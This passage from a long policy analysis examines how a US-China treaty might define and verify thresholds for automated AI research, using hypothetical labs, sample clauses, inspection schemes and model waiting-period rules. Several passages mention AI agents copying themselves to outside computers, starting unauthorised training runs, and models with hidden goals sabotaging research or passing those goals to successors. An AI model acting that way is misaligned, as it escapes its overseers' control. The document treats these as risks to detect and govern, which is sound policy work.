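| Research staff | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents per member of staff | 40 | 20 |

A threshold of 25% of chips would cover only Second Lab, and a threshold of 30 agents per member of staff would cover only Example Lab. A threshold of 15,000 research-agent chips would cover both. Each government could describe the rule it prefers as neutral, because none of the three rules refers to a country.

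The two fleets are the same size, but they don't speed up research equally. Example Lab's agents add as much work as 3,000 people. If Second Lab's agents add the same amount, its staff and agents together do the work of 5,000 people, 2.5 times what its staff would do alone. But the agents also take half of its chips away from experiments and training. Under the formula used earlier, with labour and chips mattering equally, Second Lab's research speedup is

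2.5^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 ≈ 1.1.

The same calculation gave about 1.9 for Example Lab. The laboratory with the more alarming share of chips devoted to agents has hardly accelerated.

An export rule could also push a rival across a threshold. Say Second Lab has 40,000 chips, 10,000 of them rented abroad, and uses 20,000 to run agents. If an export rule takes away the rented chips and the lab keeps all its agents running, the share of its chips used for agents rises from 50% to 67%, although it is doing no more automated research than before. If the threshold were 60%, Washington would have caused the crossing it had threatened to punish. Beijing would be foolish to accept a share-based threshold without a clause to prevent this.

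### Who would be bound, and who would object

The table covers each measure from earlier sections. The last two columns assume that the United States is still ahead and has more chips.

| Measure | Laboratory bound first | Country that reveals more | Government likelier to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-agent compute, as an amount | Both at once, but Example Lab has more spare chips to lose the use of | China | United States |
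| Research-agent compute, as a share | Second Lab | China | China |
| Research speedup | Example Lab | United States | United States |
| Removal test | Probably Example Lab, if it has better models | United States | United States |
| Labour ratio, by copies | Example Lab | Similar for both | United States |
| Task share | Probably Example Lab | United States | United States |
| Code share | Example Lab, with Second Lab soon after | Little from either | United States |
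| Human approval | Example Lab, with fewer people to approve the same work | Similar for both | United States |

The United States would have reason to object to most of these measures because its companies are further ahead. The code share is a partial exception because coding agents are easy to buy or download, so a follower could soon write as much of its code with AI as the leader does. The labour ratio and human approval favour whoever has more staff. If both fleets made the 96,000 changes a day assumed earlier, each person at Example Lab would have 96 to approve, and each person at Second Lab would have 48.

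A speedup threshold can also give a false alarm when a follower is catching up. A developer that started eight months behind and caught up in a year would have made 20 months of progress in 12, or 1.67 times the leader's pace. It could do that by copying, without automating anything. The threshold would need to distinguish catching up from acceleration from automation, and the two governments would have another question of cause to argue about.

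Counting chips would expose more Chinese secrets than American ones. Analysts can estimate how many chips American companies have from the companies' disclosures and Nvidia's sales. A full Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips, whose suppliers American prosecutors want to find, and rented chips, whose owners might then lose their licences. Beijing is also wary of monitoring built into the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require such tracking.

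The United States would lose more than China from research inspections, because its records contain methods that China doesn't have. The AI Futures Project would accept this loss as part of an international deal and make all AI research public, which would make cheating easier to spot. The group thinks it would make less sense for the United States to publish alone. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies would otherwise steal the methods.

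A bargain might therefore have China declare its chips and the United States open more of its research, so that each discloses something the other wants to see. If a treaty required only one of these disclosures, it would look like espionage to the side that had to make it.

### The leader's fear and the follower's

American opponents of a limit fear that it would erase their country's lead. Under an equal cap of 20,000 research-agent chips, for example, Example Lab would give up the option of using its other 180,000 chips for agents, while Second Lab would give up that option for only 20,000. Both companies would be allowed the same size fleet, even though Example Lab had spent five times as much on hardware.

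The AI Futures Project answers that the United States has some time to spare. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, partly because it would have no new American models to distil. If Chinese dominance seemed imminent, the United States could speed up again. The estimate fits with Fist and colleagues' view that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would let a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power match the leader's present models in roughly a year. But a year is a short time to negotiate and test an inspection system, and the estimate could easily be wrong by several months.

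The American lead is also less secure than it looks. Fist and colleagues write that American companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. A state that stole a model capable of fully automated AI research could use it to train the next one, and the eight-month lead would immediately disappear. This risk is the best selfish reason for the United States to want a limit that binds both countries, since a limit on American companies alone wouldn't restrict a stolen copy in China.

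The follower fears the opposite, that a treaty would keep it in second place. If both laboratories could use no more than 10% of their chips to run agents, Example Lab could keep its 40,000 agents, but Second Lab would have to cut back to 8,000. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain and America in 1922, but had abandoned the naval treaties by the end of 1936.

Fist and colleagues' recommendations would do little to reassure Beijing, because a Chinese official could fairly read them as a plan to widen the American lead and then make it permanent. They propose export controls that could raise the American advantage in computing power to well over a hundredfold. Together with action on distillation, these controls might extend the lead to more than two years. Fist and colleagues also propose cooperating with China on the risks of automated research. They argue that a longer lead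 would let American companies be more cautious and give Washington more leverage.

A rule about which models may do research raises the same conflict. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a domestic rule, that companies automate AI R&D only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If both countries adopted this rule and each used its own models, American agents would be nine months behind the frontier and Chinese agents about 17 months behind. A fixed ceiling on the capability of research models would instead stop American companies first and let Chinese companies catch up to the ceiling.

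An equal limit on research-agent compute, set above what either country's laboratories use today, is probably the easiest compromise to defend in both capitals. Neither side would have to shut anything down when the limit took effect. China would be protected from a sudden surge in research on the much larger American stock of chips, while the United States would gain some protection against theft and against China eventually making enough chips of its own. The United States would still be giving up more potential, so its officials would probably ask for something in return, such as China declaring its chips.

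### Two thresholds from a joint workshop

Researchers from both countries have already written definitions together. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds that came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Six of its 13 authors worked at Chinese institutions: Fudan University, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The others came from Western nonprofits and the Canadian institute Mila, and none of the 13 spoke for a government.

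A laboratory crosses the first threshold when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". Clymer and colleagues say this has happened if giving up the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. This test is easier to meet than Ajeya Cotra's "parity", which compares the agents with the whole staff.

Example Lab has crossed the threshold, because giving up its agents would halve its pace, while losing all its staff would slow it by 40%, and losing half of them would hardly slow it more than that. Second Lab is harder to judge, because the definition doesn't specify what happens to the agents' chips. The laboratory would lose about 37% of its pace if the chips stood idle, but only 11% if it used them for experiments. A treaty would have to specify what happens to them, and two governments could still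 disagree about both losses because nobody has observed either.

The second threshold concerns danger rather than labour. A laboratory crosses it if its agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues put limits on each part:

- "Rapidly" means, for example, within a year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
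- "Little" computing power means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time.
- The human help is no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

The third limit is very generous. A developer that trains its models with a tenth of the leader's computing power could use almost 1,000 times its usual amount and still count as using "little". Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for this threshold because they think forecasting such an improvement needs kinds of evidence that are hard to specify in advance.

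The paper also calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so it is weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem. People can accept a definition more easily when it won't be used to justify bombing a data centre. The paper recommends that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse computing power, protect their software from theft, and report dangerous new capabilities to their home governments. Rival governments would not receive those reports. Still, the paper shows agreement on a comparison that could be expressed in numbers, which the 2024 statement requiring "human approval" did not offer.

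### Chinese frameworks on self-improving AI

Chinese official texts address loss of human control more directly than they address automated research. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that listed future systems that might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power. The second version, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. Both versions describe behaviour that should worry regulators, but neither sets a level of research automation at which anyone must act.

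The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" as one of seven areas of risk, with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. In results from July 2025, none of the models the laboratory tested reached even the yellow line for this risk. Those results don't describe today's models, but they show that a major Chinese institution already tests for the same danger as American companies do. An American negotiator could start from the laboratory's framework instead of asking China to adopt an American company's policy.

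Scepticism about intelligence explosions may still make Beijing reluctant to talk about speed. It is more used to talking about human control. At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. A definition based on whether progress still depends on people fits that language better than one based on whether its pace has doubled.

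China also cares about who writes the rules. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles around it (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). If Washington agreed on a definition with its allies and then presented it to Beijing, Beijing would probably object on the same grounds.

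### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, during a round of talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular AI dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but doesn't mention automated research. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

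The two governments published different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version refers to "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Superintelligence in the usual sense doesn't exist yet, so a lawyer could argue that the American text covers no current system. The American text also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text promised it "in" November.

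These differences matter little because the dialogue imposes no duties, but the same carelessness in a clause about automated research would be a serious problem.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. He said a direct channel would let either side warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). As of 17 November the next talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

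Two days later, Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new American chip curbs were among the threats to the détente.

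Trump objected to global rules, which may leave room for a narrow agreement between two countries. Fist and colleagues suggest using the dialogue to write shared guidelines on the risks of automated AI R&D and to discuss which verification technologies each side would trust. They point out that companies from both countries signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

A shared definition of an "AI incident" would be an easier place to start than a threshold. Both governments could agree to report cases in which a company's agents start a training run without authorisation or copy themselves to outside computers. Clymer and colleagues single out unauthorised training runs as something developers must be able to detect, and the Chinese framework lists self-copying as a risk. These reports wouldn't have to reveal how many chips a country had or how it trained its models. They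 wouldn't show how automated a laboratory was, but they would give officials practice at applying shared terms consistently.

### What other states could accept

Britain, the European Union and most other states have few laboratories that a high threshold would bind, so they could accept almost any of the measures without giving up much directly. They would care more about what happens on their territory, because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries. If one side threatened to sabotage a laboratory that crossed the threshold, the target might be a data centre in Thailand or Norway. A host government would want a say in the definition before it agreed to admit inspectors, and it would object to a treaty that made it legitimate to attack a building on its soil.

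The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so EU regulators would be familiar with a limit expressed in computing power. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for abilities relevant to autonomous research and could help check a laboratory's claims, though China might not regard Britain, a close American ally, as neutral.

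An international network of government AI institutes has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Fist and colleagues want the network to work with China on common guidelines and verification methods. Singapore or Kenya might be a more acceptable host for that work than Washington or London. Testing a definition there on invented cases like Second Lab wouldn't commit anyone to a limit.

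## Writing the clause and setting the numbers

A treaty clause has to turn measurements into a yes or a no. Whether AI R&D at the hypothetical Example Lab counts as automated depends on which measure the drafters pick. Most thresholds in the table are also invented, but the 25% in the removal test comes from Ajeya Cotra and the doubling of speed from Anthropic's policy.

| Measure | Example Lab | Threshold | Automated? |
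|---|---|---|---|
| Task share, all tasks weighted equally | 90% | 85% | Yes |
| Task share, weighted by experimental compute | 20% | 85% | No |
| Code share, leaving out code from ordinary software | 96% | 95% | Yes |
| Research speedup | 2, or 1.9 after allowing for the chips the agents use | 2 | Disputed |
| Removal test | 40% slower without the staff | Less than 25% slower | No |
| Labour ratio, by hours | 120 to 1 | 10 to 1 | Yes |
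| Labour ratio, by output | 3 to 1 | 10 to 1 | No |
| Research-agent compute, as an amount | 20,000 chips | 15,000 chips | Yes |
| Research-agent compute, as a share | 10% | 25% | No |
| Human approval | A person approves every change | Any change without approval | No |

For task share, labour ratio and compute, changing the weights or the unit is enough to reverse the answer on whether the threshold has been crossed. The sample clauses below illustrate ways to write a definition and are not recommendations.

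### A single number

The simplest clause uses one measure:

> A laboratory has crossed the threshold when its research agents use an average of more than 15,000 reference chips over any 30 days.

An annex would define a research agent and a reference chip, and explain how to convert counts of other chips into reference-chip equivalents. Example Lab has crossed this threshold, and two governments with the same inspection records would agree that it has.

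However, the clause has the same weaknesses as any fixed cap on chips. It doesn't account for what the agents achieve. Also, at the rate of improvement used earlier, 15,000 chips would run about 53,000 agents after a year, more than Example Lab has today.

### Any, all or two out of three

Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics in combination, because no single one tracks automation perfectly and each can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, they would be especially concerned if AI was playing a larger part in high-stakes decisions while people were also finding more defects in its work. They had monitoring in mind. A treaty would also have to specify how many conditions a laboratory must meet:

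> A laboratory has crossed the threshold when it meets [any / all / two] of these conditions in the same quarter:
> (a) its research agents use more than 15,000 reference chips;
> (b) AI does at least 85% of the tasks listed in the annex, weighted equally;
> (c) an agreed trial shows that its progress would slow by less than 25% without its research staff.

Example Lab meets (a) and (b) but not (c), so it has crossed under "any" and "two" but not under "all".

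Requiring all of the conditions instead of any one of them reduces false alarms but misses more crossings. Suppose the conditions err independently, and each wrongly flags 10% of the laboratories below the danger point and misses 20% of those beyond it.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at a laboratory below the danger point | Chance of missing a laboratory beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| One condition alone | 10% | 20% |
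| Any of the three | 27% | 0.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% |
| Two of the three | 2.8% | 10% |

Under "any", a laboratory below the danger point avoids a false alarm only if it meets none of the three conditions, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). Under "all", a dangerous laboratory is detected only if it meets all three, which happens 51% of the time (0.8³). With 19 laboratories below the danger point and one beyond it, "any" would produce about five false alarms, and "all" would miss the dangerous laboratory about half the time.

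In practice the errors would not be independent. A hidden data centre, for example, would lower the measured chip count and hide the tasks that AI did there. If the errors always coincided, three conditions would be no better than one.

The choice also affects how hard the threshold is to evade. Suppose Example Lab's agents improved until it met (c) as well. Under "all", the lab could still stay below the threshold by evading only the easiest condition, for example by handing four tasks back to people in name only, whereas under "any" it would have to evade all three.

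### A low screen and an inspection

A clause can also use a number only to decide where inspectors go:

> A laboratory must admit inspectors when its internal inference exceeds 5,000 reference chips. The inspectors must determine whether the laboratory's progress still depends on its staff's decisions. If it does not, the laboratory has crossed the threshold.

Example Lab uses at least 50,000 chips for internal inference if its tests and data generation count, so inspectors would visit the lab. They would focus on the six kinds of task that people still do. The inspectors would probably place the lab below the threshold if its staff often changed or rejected the agents' proposals. If the staff accepted every proposal, the lab would have crossed the threshold, regardless of what it claimed in its paperwork.

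The inspection could include comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed partly because it is unclear what value of the existing automation metrics "indicates excessive risk". Failing an audit would give good reason to doubt that the staff were making the decisions, though passing one would not settle the question under this clause.

The screen can be crude, because a false alarm leads only to an inspection. Suppose it flags 60% of laboratories below the danger point and 98% of those beyond it. If inspectors then wrongly find against 5% of the flagged safe laboratories and wrongly clear 10% of the flagged dangerous ones, 3% of all safe laboratories would face a false finding and 12% of all dangerous ones would go undetected. That is about as accurate as the two-out-of-three rule, but it would take about 12 inspections for every 20 laboratories.

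Inspectors could also notice automated research that did not resemble anything on a task list. But whether progress "depends on" people is a matter of judgement, so American and Chinese inspectors could disagree after seeing the same evidence.

The AI Futures Project has described a regime that relies on judgement even more. Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with a limit, such as 1% a month. In August 2026 the group considered this the ideal regime if governments could run it well, but warned that a malicious government could use it against a company it disliked. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that by December the group was arguing that this approach should not be used yet.

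### How far below the danger point

A threshold set at the danger point leaves no time to respond. Imagine that reports take three months to arrive, inspectors need one month to check them, a dispute takes two months, and the governments need six more to agree on a response and carry it out. They would need a year's warning. If the number of agents at a laboratory grows *g*-fold a year and the response takes *t* years, then

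threshold = danger level ÷ *g*^*t*

If the drafters believed the danger began at 200,000 agents, and fleets grew 4.6-fold a year, as total capacity to run agents recently has, they would set the threshold at about 43,000 to allow a year to respond. A government that could respond in six months could set it at about 93,000. Example Lab, with 40,000 agents, is just below the lower figure.

The calculation assumes steady growth, but Example Lab could switch its 70,000 experiment chips to running agents and go from 40,000 to 180,000 agents within hours. A margin therefore needs a second rule that limits fleet growth, for example to 10% a month. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments consider a similar limit on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.

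They also calculate, from estimates of how quickly AI research gets harder, that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. At that pace, a 60-day appeal would allow as much progress as about 20 months at today's pace. The estimates rest on limited data, and limited computing power or long training runs could slow progress. Still, the possibility of such rapid progress during an appeal is a strong reason to agree on the response beforehand, as they recommend.

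Fist and colleagues also want thresholds set in advance, through guidelines from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The guidelines would include "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a certain capability or level of risk triggers a specified response. Fist and colleagues value the planning itself and do not think the present level of automation justifies carrying out such a plan. They offer these options as illustrations, not proposals:

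| Subject | Possible threshold |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI R&D | Models improve by more than a set amount over a set time, on tests they have not yet mastered |
| Cyberattacks | An AI system develops an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, such as RSA or AES |
| Biological weapons | Someone could use an AI system to design and make an effective weapon with commercial equipment costing less than a set amount |
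| Misalignment | A model reaches a set result in a company's internal tests, or its misbehaviour causes a set amount of harm over a set period |

None of the options has a number yet. The last three are closer to actual harm than any measure of automation is. But by the time AI can help someone make an effective biological weapon, or has already caused serious harm, a rival state may have lost the chance to respond early. These thresholds suit the shift to safer work that Fist and colleagues have in mind, but a state deciding whether to sabotage a foreign laboratory would need an earlier signal.

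### Revising the numbers and settling disputes

Any number would soon be out of date, and either government might prefer the old one. A treaty could therefore include a default:

> The parties shall review the chip limit every January and July. If they do not agree on a new limit within 60 days, the limit falls by a quarter.

After one failed review, the limit of 15,000 chips would fall to 11,250, and after a second to about 8,440. Two such cuts a year would almost exactly offset the 1.77-fold growth in the number of agents each chip can run. But a government whose laboratories were far below the limit could exploit this default by blocking agreement to tighten the limit on its rival.

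Governments can also agree on a number and disagree about whether a laboratory has reached it. METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, so the extra chips account for much of the acceleration. If the overall pace doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7 on METR's estimate (2^0.8) and less than about 1.4 on Tadepalli's (2^0.5). Anthropic would then have passed a threshold of 1.5 according to METR's estimate but not Tadepalli's.

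A treaty could send such disputes to a panel of three, with one member from each country and a third whom both accept. The panel would have 14 days to decide whether the laboratory had crossed the threshold, but it would not decide what should follow. The laboratory could not give its agents more chips until the panel ruled. Either government could ignore the ruling, but it would have to do so openly.

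Giving one government wide discretion would be riskier. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Rival states would each suspect the other of doing this.

### Limiting which models may do research

Some proposals restrict which AI models may do AI R&D instead of measuring automation. The AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month rule, under which a company's newest models could not help build their successors. Models would probably reach the public before they began doing research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a model with hidden goals was capable enough to sabotage research or pass those goals on to its successor. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion might accept the rule too, because it slows progress most in the fast scenarios they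 don't expect.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a shorter wait in an outline for American legislation. The passage Lifland quotes describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI makes calculations on a company's chips more efficient, and at the other, models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants a line somewhere between the two. Under the proposal, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

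Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

Other proposals start the waiting period at a different point. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when the company sends an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model. The wait would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start Amodei's waiting period only when the public can use the model. He reasons that if a company can't release a model safely, it shouldn't trust it with the more dangerous job of building the next one.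 Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would set no fixed wait but let companies use only publicly released models for internal research.

The table shows how each rule applies to a model that Example Lab finished training on 1 November 2026, registered with an auditor the same day, and released on 1 December.

| Rule | Wait | Clock starts | Agents may use the model from |
|---|---|---|---|
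| annawang | 10 days at first | Registration with an auditor | 11 November |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | End of training | 15 November |
| Brinton | None | Public release | 1 December |
| Amodei | 60 days, the shortest option | End of training | 31 December |
| Patel | 60 days | Public release | 30 January 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 9 months | End of training | 1 August 2027 |

Under these rules, inspectors would not have to rate tasks, estimate a human-only baseline or decide how many hours of an agent's work equal one hour of a person's. They would still need to know which model was doing the research and when its clock started, and a hash would help establish both.

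The drafters would still have to define what counts as a new model, because developers save many versions during training and may keep improving a model after release. In annawang's version, the rule covers a model family once any of its versions is "substantially more capable" than the last model to finish its wait. That avoids a new wait for every small update, but the parties would have to agree on how to test capability and how large an improvement counts as substantial.

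They would also have to define AI R&D, which raises the problem of scope again. The AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing was research. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. annawang's proposal would avoid most of these judgments by banning all internal use except safety testing. That is simpler to check, but it would also stop Example Lab's accountant from asking the new model about an invoice. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named version early to respond to a specific incident.

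The rules also don't remove the need to track computing power, because a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule about delaying internal use needs verified records of what a company's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could produce these records by logging every job, classifying it as capabilities work or not, and publishing the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that meant 6% of all chips, Example Lab could misuse 12,000 of them, enough for 24,000 agents.

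The shorter waits would delay progress only slightly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the one still waiting. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use versions of the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence.

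A waiting period also doesn't define full automation. Once a nine-month-old model could run all of Example Lab's research, the lab could stop using human researchers without breaking the rule. A "freeze", which bans models above a fixed level of capability from doing research, would prevent this if the level were low enough. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period or freeze, which has longer-term benefits.

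### Whether a more concrete line drifts from the danger

All these clauses face the objection that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit raised this objection in an interview with Field and colleagues, who invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each. They recruited seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

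The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. Anthropic's model Claude sorted the 25 participants by whether they favoured such lines. One researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and nobody else checked them. The participants' division of opinion is therefore a poor guide to the whole field.

The clause with a limit of 15,000 chips supports the forecaster's objection, because it is the most concrete of the sample clauses and within a year it would allow a larger fleet than the one it forbids today. But adding detail doesn't always make a definition drift. If a removal test specified how long the staff would be away and how many chips the agents could use, it would be more concrete and still measure dependence on people. A definition drifts when it replaces the danger with something easier to count.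 A low screen followed by an inspection limits the harm, because a laboratory flagged by mistake is inspected rather than attacked.

A researcher at one of the leading companies told Field and colleagues that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. For example, if governments had drawn a red line in 2025 at AI writing 80% of merged code, Anthropic would have crossed it by May 2026, and no intelligence explosion followed. A former employee of a leading company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A rival government might well accept a crude rule it can trust, since it has little reason to trust more sophisticated supervision inside a foreign laboratory.

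Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and some of them wanted mandatory reporting. A treaty could include both by requiring laboratories to report every measure in the first table and attaching consequences to only one or two. Governments could then use the reports to choose better thresholds. But building up that record would take time, and as another participant warned, red lines that come too late are useless when people need them.
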